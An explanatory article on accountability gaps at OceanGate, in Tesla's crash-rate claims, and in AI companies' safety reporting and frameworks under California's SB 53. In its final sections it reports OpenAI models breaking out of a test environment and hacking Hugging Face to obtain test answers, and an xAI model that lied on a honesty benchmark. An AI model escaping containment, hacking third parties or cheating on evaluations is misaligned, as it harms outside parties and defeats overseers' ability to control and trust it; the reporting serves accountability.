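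Critics in 2018 could not have foreseen some of the later damage. OceanGate left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for much of the winter of 2022–23, where it repeatedly froze and thawed. The company had not accepted a $1,750 quote for a cover.

### Why the letter had no effect

Rush could ignore the letter because nobody with power over him had received it. The signatories had addressed it only to him, and Kohnen later described it in ON&T's *TAKE 5* as "a private correspondence". The public learned of it in June 2023, when The New York Times obtained a copy during the search for the missing submersible.

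It was also unclear which regulator should have acted. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that American law applied and that the Titan needed a certificate to carry even one paying passenger. But the agency certified passenger submersibles only to 150 feet, roughly the depth that rescue divers can reach. Its guidance dated from 1993, and it had no office specialising in submersibles. OceanGate never registered the Titan, called its customers "mission specialists" and took them to a wreck in international waters. After the Bahamas told the company in 2019 that it would have to have the vessel classed, OceanGate dropped the idea of registering there. Canadian officials knew that the Titan was operating from St. John's but not that it was unregistered, and they never inspected it. By contrast, the FAA had the power to ground the aircraft that Boeing's critics were concerned about.

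Customers, who paid up to $250,000 each, might have acted on the letter if they had seen it. The liability waiver for the 2023 expedition gave them some warning. It mentioned death nine times and stated that no regulatory body had certified the submersible. But OceanGate usually went through the waiver with customers only after they had paid and travelled to the ship, when it was too late for a refund. People are used to alarming language in waivers, and would have found it harder to dismiss a letter in which dozens of submersible experts called the company's claims misleading, though some customers would no doubt have gone anyway.

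Fear of being sued probably mattered less to the signatories than to OceanGate's employees. The Coast Guard did not report any legal threat against the signatories, and OceanGate sued Lochridge three months after their letter, so his case can't explain why they kept the letter private. The lawsuit may well have discouraged later critics. Washington State, where OceanGate was based, had no law at the time against suits meant to silence people, because its supreme court had struck down the previous one in 2015.

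### Did the rules hold back innovation?

OceanGate had a serious argument. Engineers wrote the standards for deep submersibles around metal hulls, and a new material can't have an established standard until somebody has built with it. If every newcomer has to wait years for approval, only governments and a few very rich people will be able to dive deep. The industry's good safety record might also be partly due to how few people dive that deep. Rush evidently believed in his design, since he took the same risk as his passengers.

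The Coast Guard's investigators accepted part of this. Industry leaders told them the 150-foot limit was stifling new passenger operations and might be tempting companies like OceanGate to break the rules. The investigators' first recommendation was to review the guidance and set out a clear process for certifying novel designs.

But the letter's signatories had offered a way to approve designs that the rules didn't cover. OceanGate could have kept its carbon fibre and tested it in front of an outside surveyor. Its point about operator error is also weaker than it looks. Kohnen told Marine Technology News that of the roughly ten submersibles able to reach the *Titanic*, only the Titan was uncertified. If hulls seldom fail, one likely reason is that independent surveyors have checked nearly all of them. OceanGate's own operators weren't especially careful either. To save time, Rush had the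 front dome secured with four bolts instead of the intended 18, and in 2021 it fell off while the crew was hauling the Titan aboard.

Proper testing might still have ended the project, because by 2023 OceanGate was so short of money that it had asked employees to go without pay for a while. In that case, the rules would have stopped an innovation that OceanGate could not afford to make safe.

The Coast Guard's investigators now want American submersibles carrying anyone other than the owner to meet a classification society's standards. In April 2026 Canada's transport department issued a bulletin on requirements for passenger submersibles. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada pointed out that such bulletins cannot be enforced and recommended binding rules.

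## Tesla's crash-rate figures and the analysts who recalculated them

Tesla has published crash rates for its driver-assistance software since 2018, so its critics have had numbers to work with, whereas OceanGate's critics asked for tests that the company never ran. Autopilot, the older system, steers, brakes and accelerates, mainly on highways. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also does this on city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla claims that cars using this software crash far less often than others. The first figure that outsiders challenged, however, came from the government.

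### The 40 percent claim

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died in Florida when his Model S, running on Autopilot, hit a truck that was crossing the highway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, investigated and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. In its closing report, NHTSA (2017) also used Tesla's data for 43,781 cars to compare how often airbags went off before and after the installation of Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot. It found that the crash rate "dropped by almost 40 percent". According to a footnote, the rates covered all driving, whether or not Autopilot was on. The report did not give the number of crashes or miles.

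Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, tweeted the sentence the same day. Fortune (2017) wrote that the data supported his claim that Autopilot was preventing accidents and even saving lives.

Quality Control Systems Corp., a small data-analysis firm in Maryland, asked NHTSA for the data in February 2017 under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency missed its own deadline, and the firm sued in June. NHTSA refused the request only after being sued, arguing that disclosure would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court opinion went against the agency, government lawyers released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request. The firm, which had paid for the lawsuit itself, published its analysis, *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System*, in February 2019.

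NHTSA counted 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer was installed and 192 in 235.9 million miles afterwards. The rate fell 39 percent, from 1.33 to 0.81 crashes per million miles. But the mileage totals were incomplete, because for most of the cars Tesla had not supplied the exact mileage at which Autosteer was installed. NHTSA counted the unknown miles as zero but still included the crashes.

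| What the data contained | Cars | Airbag crashes before Autosteer | Miles counted before Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million |
| One reading before installation and a later one after it | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million |
| Only a reading after installation | 14,260 | 15 | None |
| No reading from around installation | 14,791 | 3 | None |

(Another 135 cars had other gaps.)

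Eighteen of the "before" crashes therefore had no matching mileage. Leaving them out lowers the "before" rate to 1.05 and the improvement to 22 percent. The 8,881 cars with two readings are a bigger problem, because the distance they covered between the readings was 2.6 times the distance NHTSA counted before installation. If half of those unassigned miles came before Autosteer and half after, the overall before and after rates would be equal, at about 0.72. Nobody outside Tesla knows the real split, so the data don't support a fall of 40 percent or of any other size.

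For the 5,714 cars with complete records, the crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles, an increase of 59 percent. This is the weaker part of the firm's work because the data included only cars that lasted until the software arrived. Any car wrecked earlier was left out along with its crash, so the "before" rate may be too low, as the firm itself pointed out. The firm also questioned whether even these records were accurate, because cars with more miles were less likely to have crashed. It had shown that NHTSA's number was unfounded, but not that Autosteer was dangerous. Insurance data it cited suggested a modest benefit, with 13 percent fewer collision claims on cars with Autopilot but no significant change in injury claims.

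Tesla objected that the firm had used only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars, according to Autocar's *Tesla Autosteer ability to reduce accidents challenged by report*. The 59 percent figure was based on only those cars, but the firm had left out the others because their mileage data was incomplete. NHTSA said it was reviewing the analysis "with interest". The agency had already begun to back away from its claim, and by May 2018 it was calling its own calculation "cursory".

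### How much of the advantage comes from the road

By then Tesla was publishing its own figures every quarter. The motoring writer Hareyan reported that for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla claimed one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, against a US average of one per 702,000 miles, a ratio of about nine to one.

People use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, estimated how much this affects Tesla's crash rates. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (2023), he compared Autopilot with the most similar group in Tesla's reports, Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking switched on.

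He took the missing information from two studies of everyday driving. In one, which covered 25 Teslas, 93 percent of Autopilot miles but 30 percent of manual miles were on freeways. The other recorded 3,500 drivers across the United States, who did 28 percent of their driving on freeways and crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads.

In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures worked out at 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 for manual driving. Let f be Autopilot's crash rate on freeways, and assume that its rate on other roads is 2.01 times as high. Then

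0.93f + 0.07 × 2.01f = 23.9, so f ≈ 22.32.

If people had used Autopilot on the national mix of roads, its crash rate would have been

0.28 × 22.32 + 0.72 × 2.01 × 22.32 ≈ 38.6.

The manual figure changes little, from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual drivers already used a typical mix of roads. Autopilot's advantage for the quarter shrinks from 51 percent to 22 percent. Over the eleven quarters that Goodall examined, the average advantage fell from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of those quarters Autopilot did somewhat worse than manual driving.

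Goodall's result depends heavily on the 2.01 ratio, which he calculated from crashes serious enough to report to the police because he thought they came closest to Tesla's definition. In the same study, airbags went off about as often per mile on freeways as elsewhere, and a ratio based on airbags alone would have left Autopilot's advantage intact. But the study recorded only about nine airbag crashes, too few to rely on. Tesla provided better evidence in 2025, when it estimated from its manually driven cars that major collisions were about three times as frequent per mile off the highway as on it. Using that ratio in Goodall's method eliminates Autopilot's advantage for early 2021.

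Driver age matters less. Goodall found that adjusting for it would raise Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent, because Americans aged 16 to 24, who crash the most, hold 12 percent of driving licences but made up under 1 percent of Tesla owners in a 2018 survey. The adjustment affects comparisons with the general public more than comparisons between Teslas, but Goodall did not compare Teslas directly with the public because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

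*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2023) describes a problem with the past crash figures that Tesla revised in January 2023. Tesla said it had found double-counted crashes and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. It also combined the rates for manual driving with safety features on and with them off. For early 2021, the separate rates had been 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without. The combined rate was 101.6, which would mean that drivers hardly ever used the features, although a Tesla turns on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive. In eight of the eleven quarters, the combined rate was higher than both original rates, which is impossible for an average of the two. Autopilot's apparent advantage over manual driving in early 2021 grew from about two to one to nearly five to one.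 Goodall could not tell whether Tesla had reclassified some crashes or left some out.

### The 2025 safety report

In November 2025 Tesla published a much fuller report on FSD. A few weeks earlier, a co-chief executive of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had urged the industry to release more data (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Tesla now separated FSD from Autopilot and highways from other roads, and explained how it counted crashes. Critics had wanted much of this for years, though Tesla didn't credit them.

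Tesla's main claim was that cars using FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the US average. By February 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in North America, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one per 5.3 million miles. Electrek gave Tesla's figure for the average US driver as one per 660,000 miles.

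Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous-vehicle safety, reviewed the report on his blog within days. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he pointed out that Tesla counted its own crashes mainly when an airbag went off, but took the national figure from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing after crashes too mild to set off the airbags, so the mismatch makes other drivers look worse.

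Reuters later reported a recalculation of Tesla's figures, in an investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026). Tesla executives had been saying since July 2025 that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison using only airbag-deployment crashes for both FSD and human drivers, and the ratio fell to about three. He warned that this did not mean FSD was three times safer, because the comparison had other flaws. For example, the average Tesla was 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and most new cars of any make have crash-avoidance features that old ones lack.

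Comparing Teslas with other Teslas removes the difference in vehicle age. On highways, the 2025 report gave 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 1.5 million for the US average and 5 million for manually driven Teslas with safety features on. Teslas using FSD therefore went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle but, as Koopman calculated, only 1.8 times as far as the manually driven Teslas.

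Tesla has published a defence of its method. It acknowledged that its estimate of the US average might be too high or too low, and said it had used the towing data because they most closely matched its own. That explanation is hard to accept because the same federal source also records airbag deployments. But Tesla also argued that the comparison within its own fleet is the most valid, and that this comparison shows a clear benefit.

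This is a better argument, and Tesla has since given more evidence for it. Tesla's *Article 39*, a filing for European regulators, reports that FSD had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with safety features on, depending on the class of road. These figures largely deal with the objections about road type, vehicle age and mismatched crash definitions. Tesla concedes in the filing that it could not control for traffic, weather or time of day, and that the results are "observational associations" rather than proof of cause. Drivers may well switch FSD off when conditions get difficult. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, whereas NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a bad situation and crashes ten seconds later, the crash presumably counts as manual, which raises the manual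 crash rate as well as lowering FSD's.

Koopman concluded that a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving. Goodall thought FSD seemed to be doing fairly well on the surface, but he told a reporter that he put "very little faith in these numbers because of Tesla's past deceptions" (The Verge Today, *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*). In Europe, where the filing supports an application for EU-wide approval, Tesla claimed 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles of customer driving (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*).

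When Reuters published in May 2026, Tesla was still using the airbag comparison and the five-second window, and it kept its underlying crash data secret. By November it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a post by the critical blogger Motorhead (2026). The post also reported that airbag crashes off the highway had risen 186 percent in a year, to 414 in the first nine months of 2026. But people were also using the software far more, and the share of FSD miles driven off highways had grown from 36 to 42 percent. That larger off-highway share would worsen the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

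### Robotaxi crashes and blacked-out reports

Tesla began carrying passengers in robotaxis in Austin in June 2025, at first with a human safety monitor in each car. It reported 14 crashes to NHTSA in about eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash every 57,000 miles, and compared that with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for an average driver. At the average driver's rate, the robotaxis would have had three or four crashes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

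But this comparison has the same fault as Tesla's. Companies have to report even fairly light crashes of automated cars, whereas a "minor collision" in Tesla's statistics seems to mean an impact that nearly set off the airbags. On the other hand, the safety monitors probably prevented some crashes. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, relayed the later news that Tesla's Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, had crashed eight times in two months of service. That count is hard to interpret without the mileage.

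Outsiders could settle some of this by reading what happened in each crash, but Tesla routinely blacks out the details of FSD crashes as confidential business information. Koopman wrote that no other company redacts so much. Reporters have tried to fill the gaps. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) follows the fatal cases, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, reports on an investigation that identified three more. Some recent robotaxi reports are readable. One from Dallas, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, describes a car hitting a pothole at about 29 mph, after which a passenger reported seeking medical care.

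### Waymo's figures

Waymo's cars drive without anyone at the wheel, so their crash record doesn't depend on a supervising driver. The company publishes crash and mileage data and compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, counting the same type of crash for both and adjusting for the roads its cars use. Outside researchers have worked with it on some of these studies, which appear in peer-reviewed journals. Waymo claims its cars have 79 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. That advantage would disappear only if its estimate of the human crash rate were nearly five times too high.

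Waymo's early benchmarks covered only surface streets. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) added separate freeway rates, using police reports and mileage from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. All five authors worked for Waymo, so the company still does much of its own safety analysis. Comparisons of minor crashes are also less certain than those of airbag crashes, because people don't report many small collisions to the police and researchers have to estimate how many.

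In early 2026, David Zipper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in an article quoted by Fortune (2026) that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. That seems too sceptical for airbag crashes in the cities where Waymo operates. His argument is more persuasive for deaths because they are so rare. By the rule of three, a company's cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that they match the national average.

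Other critics object to judging safety by averages at all. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*, published by the association that co-hosts the System Safety List, argues for weighing legal and ethical questions as well. A robotaxi can have a low crash rate and still behave dangerously in particular situations. In April 2026, for example, Texas officials said five Waymos had blocked emergency crews responding to a shooting.

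### Courts, regulators and viral videos

Tesla's losses in court have mainly concerned its product names and the design of Autopilot. In 2025 a Florida jury returned a $243 million verdict over a crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a young woman, and Tesla appealed. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former NHTSA adviser who has long criticised the company, testified for the plaintiffs. According to Koopman, Tesla had claimed not to have crash data that the car had sent it. In December 2025 a California judge found that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively, and the company dropped the name from its marketing to avoid a suspension, according to Rallies' *Tesla’s FSD Logs 8.2B Miles with 7x Fewer Collisions*. A certified class action over FSD advertising, which The Next Web described in June 2026, covers statements made before the 2025 safety report.

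No regulator has ruled on the crash statistics. NHTSA had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot in May 2026, but when Reuters asked the agency about the safety claims, it referred the reporters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices false advertising. The commission declined to comment and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

On June 16, 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the analysts' objections in a letter to NHTSA, published by Markey's office (2026). They listed the airbag mismatch, the age of the vehicles and the five-second window, and cited Koopman's blog for the point that a badly wrecked car may never transmit its crash data. They asked whether NHTSA had ever checked Tesla's claims and urged it to make companies report their mileage. The agency had said a few weeks earlier that it collects crash reports to spot defects early, not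 to compare companies.

Tesla seems to have responded faster to videos than to statistics. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making mistakes. One project began after a video showed FSD shutting down because sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch had blinded a camera. Another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings.

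## AI releases that missed the company's own safety commitments

The largest AI companies have promised governments in writing that they will publish safety reports, so critics can sometimes just check whether a report exists, rather than argue about statistical methods as Tesla's critics had to. Since January 2026, a California law has also required these companies to follow their own published safety frameworks.

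### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 several leading AI companies, including Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments at the White House. They pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), each report was to cover the company's safety evaluations, significant limits on the model's performance, its effects on risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

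That October the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct, and the companies that accepted it promised to report publicly on what their systems could and couldn't do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to adopt safety frameworks, be open about how they applied them, and explain whether governments, academics or other outsiders helped assess the risks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had not joined the White House pledge but signed the one in Seoul.

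These promises left the companies considerable discretion. The White House pledge didn't apply to models weaker than those already on the market. At Seoul, the companies kept the right to withhold details that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. None of the pledges set a deadline for reports, and a company that broke a pledge faced no penalty beyond embarrassment.

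### Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a safety report, and promoted it as its most capable model so far. When Fortune asked why there was no report, a Google DeepMind spokesperson replied on April 2 that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It still hadn't appeared a week later. Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the British or American government's AI institutes had tested the model, although it had promised in Seoul to explain this kind of thing.

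Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the reporters that such failures were "particularly disappointing" because the companies had made the promises voluntarily. He wanted lawmakers to write transparency rules that companies couldn't evade.

Google published a technical report on April 17, 23 days after the launch, and critics found it short on detail. Press coverage may have hurried Google along, but the company had said on April 2 that a report was coming, so it might have appeared that month anyway. OpenAI had also published late that year, releasing Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, weeks before its system card.

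OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, also without a card. Journalists asked about it within days, and a spokesperson answered that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get one. The company had a reasonable case under the White House pledge, which applied to models more powerful than the state of the art. Although GPT-4.1 was better at programming than some models then on sale, it was weaker than o3, which OpenAI released two days later with a card. But the pledge didn't set out who decides whether a model qualifies, and in practice the company selling the model decided.

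xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, with no safety report at all. Some of the most prominent objections came from researchers at competitors, among them Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. They had an obvious interest in criticising xAI, but anyone could check whether they were right. xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had published no results. It published a model card on August 20, after 42 days.

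That month xAI also published a full version of its safety framework, six months after the deadline it had agreed to at Seoul. An earlier draft was mostly placeholders. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the work of an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, the new framework contained an unusually precise rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, which tests whether models under pressure state things they don't believe.

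A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for programming. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may matter more in a programming model, since such models often carry out long tasks with little supervision. The objection has some force, but even readers who reject it could see that xAI had made an exception to its rule within days of publishing it. xAI's later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just within the limit.

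### GPT-5.4 Pro and an accidental $6,000 test

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. Pro was slower and much more expensive, and OpenAI offered it for the best possible performance on complex tasks. The system card covered only Thinking. Two safety researchers pointed this out in an online post. They had found the problem by accident while testing earlier models.

The researchers were working on a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and meant to run GPT-5.2 Thinking on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research. Their AI assistant ran GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which cost about $6,000. Pro's scores were surprisingly high. On questions about the figures in scientific papers, it got 78.3 percent without tools, about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. When the researchers looked for OpenAI's own safety results to compare, they found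 that GPT-5.2 Pro didn't have a system card either.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on December 11, 2025. The first model that seemed clearly better to them was Opus 4.6, which came out eight weeks later, on February 5. Their best guess was that during those weeks, the strongest system on the market for potentially dangerous biology had no published safety results. They expected GPT-5.4 Pro to lead in the same area.

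The researchers thought it highly unlikely that Pro would cause a catastrophe, mostly because OpenAI already filters requests about biological and other weapons. They were more concerned about the precedent, and about experts underestimating what current systems could do. They said they would bet "significant money" that OpenAI had tested Pro less thoroughly than Thinking, though they had no inside information. They proposed that an existing organisation assign one to three people to test major models soon after release.

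Readers of the post pointed out that the gap went back at least to o3-pro in June 2025, earlier than the researchers had thought, and that others had complained about it at the time. They also noted that Pro was probably the ordinary model with more computing time, working through a problem several times in parallel and selecting the best answer, rather than a separate model. The researchers added a prominent correction, apologised for not having searched harder, and withdrew their remark that the safety community had largely ignored the issue, but kept their recommendations.

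### Is a model with more computing time a new product?

OpenAI had explained its reasoning before. When it released o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card because both used "the same underlying model". In the GPT-5 card, it wrote that it had not repeated most of the tests on the Pro version because results for the ordinary version were "strong proxies". One commenter on the March post explained the logic, arguing that a model is safe to sell only if it is safe whatever customers build around it, including a program that asks the same question many times and picks the best reply. If OpenAI has shown this for the ordinary version, the commenter reasoned, it adds no new danger by selling such a program itself.

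Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI's leadership on policy, had rejected this argument when o3-pro came out. He said it was called a "system card" because "the model isn't the only thing that matters", and that if OpenAI thought a full assessment wasn't worth the time, it should just say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews most major AI releases, objected that the o3 card was full of test results that would presumably be different for o3-pro.

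Some arithmetic shows how different they could be. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on a fraction p of its attempts, that the attempts are independent, and that the system can recognise a correct solution when it finds one. With n attempts, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A model that solves a problem one time in five would solve it at least once in eight independent attempts about 83 percent of the time. Real systems gain less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and can't always tell which answer is right. But a company that tests a single attempt may still greatly underestimate what the product can do.

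Whether the ordinary version is a good proxy for Pro depends on how many attempts the test counts. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the scores on hacking puzzles measure success over 12 attempts, while those for diagnosing problems in OpenAI's own research measure a single attempt.

OpenAI had also made an exception in the GPT-5 card that supports its critics. It ran the biology tests on the Pro version because, it said, extra computing could raise scores and the model was close to the "High" level in its safety framework. This seems a sensible rule, since a higher score matters most near a threshold. By early 2026 OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High for biology, so separate tests of Pro would have mattered more in areas where the models were still rated lower. Those tests would also have given outsiders the figures they were looking for.

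Outsiders also can't easily check a company's claim that two products share a model. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer on each problem. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on this newer model, which the timing and the size of the score increase make plausible but don't prove.

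The same gap is common among AI agents, which are products that use a model to browse, shop or write code for someone. Developers had published an agent-specific system card for only four of the 30 leading agents that researchers surveyed, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, said many developers documented the underlying language model but said little about the agent built on it, although the agent's tools and memory also affect its safety.

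### SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) turned some of these promises into law. The governor signed it in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They may not make misleading statements about whether they follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, which closes the loophole about deadlines. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

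The law lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company may change its plan, as long as it follows the one it has published.

Johnston's group thought OpenAI had done that within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, this rating triggers several kinds of protection. One guards against misalignment, the risk that the model might deceive its developers or sabotage their work while the company uses it heavily for its own research.

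OpenAI had not put the full misalignment safeguards in place. Near the end of the system card, it wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and "could give the impression" that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require them. OpenAI said it had meant to require them when this rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

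*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) made The Midas Project's allegation public on February 10. OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about both the text and the model.

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's reading | The critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires misalignment safeguards | When a model is rated High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy | When a model is rated High in cybersecurity |
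| Whether the wording is clear | It is ambiguous, and the note in the card gives the intended meaning | It is clear, and if it wasn't, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release |
| Whether GPT-5.3-Codex has long-range autonomy | No, according to indirect tests and internal experts | OpenAI can't show this, and an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work |

The critics have the better case on the wording. OpenAI conceded that its text could be read their way, and outsiders have only the text to go by. Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, all concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. Calvin wrote that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. If companies could reinterpret a framework after a release by citing what they had meant, the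 legal duty to follow it would do little to constrain them.

The evidence on autonomy was mixed, and most of it is in the same system card. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80 percent of OpenAI's simulated attacks on computer networks, up from 53 percent for the previous Codex model. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's AI centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours. But the security firm Irregular reported that the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one of its test suites. In Irregular's other tests, the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to.

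OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on indirect ones. It treated the ability as absent because it had seen no evidence of it. It was more cautious about hacking ability, where it had no definitive proof that the model was at the High level but rated it High because it couldn't rule this out. Had OpenAI been as cautious about autonomy, the misalignment safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of its commitments.

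For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring how its staff used Codex models, and it believed the results showed little tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring worked after the fact, and OpenAI acknowledged that it wouldn't prevent harm well enough to meet the standard for internal deployment. Its defence against the allegation therefore depended almost entirely on how it interpreted one condition in its own framework.

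The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. There was no sign of a case under SB 53 in the following months. No independent body was responsible for settling such a disagreement before a model went on sale.

### The argument returns after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other was a stronger, unreleased model. In Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Johnston brought up the February dispute again. He said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked what had become of the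 safeguards.

He was right that OpenAI could no longer use its February defence for these models, which had reportedly operated on their own for days. But they were newer and more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI had misjudged the earlier model. It shows only that, within about five months, OpenAI had models with the ability it had been unable to measure properly.

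Several experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had pledged to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston said the models met the definition on a plain reading, but he noticed a possible loophole. The definition refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have included the most severe kind. When Nolan asked, OpenAI didn't answer directly and promised a technical report after its review. It later gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September.

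### Frameworks written for the law

By then OpenAI had a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, which it had published in May to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also committed to assigning the model a risk tier from one to three in each category.

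The Midas Project alleged three new violations on September 14, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control, the danger the July attack had made most prominent.

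OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched regulatory requirements. That answer doesn't account for the missing tiers, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally and left them out of the cards or never assigned them. This allegation is still easier to check than the one from February, because a reader only has to look for four numbers in each card.

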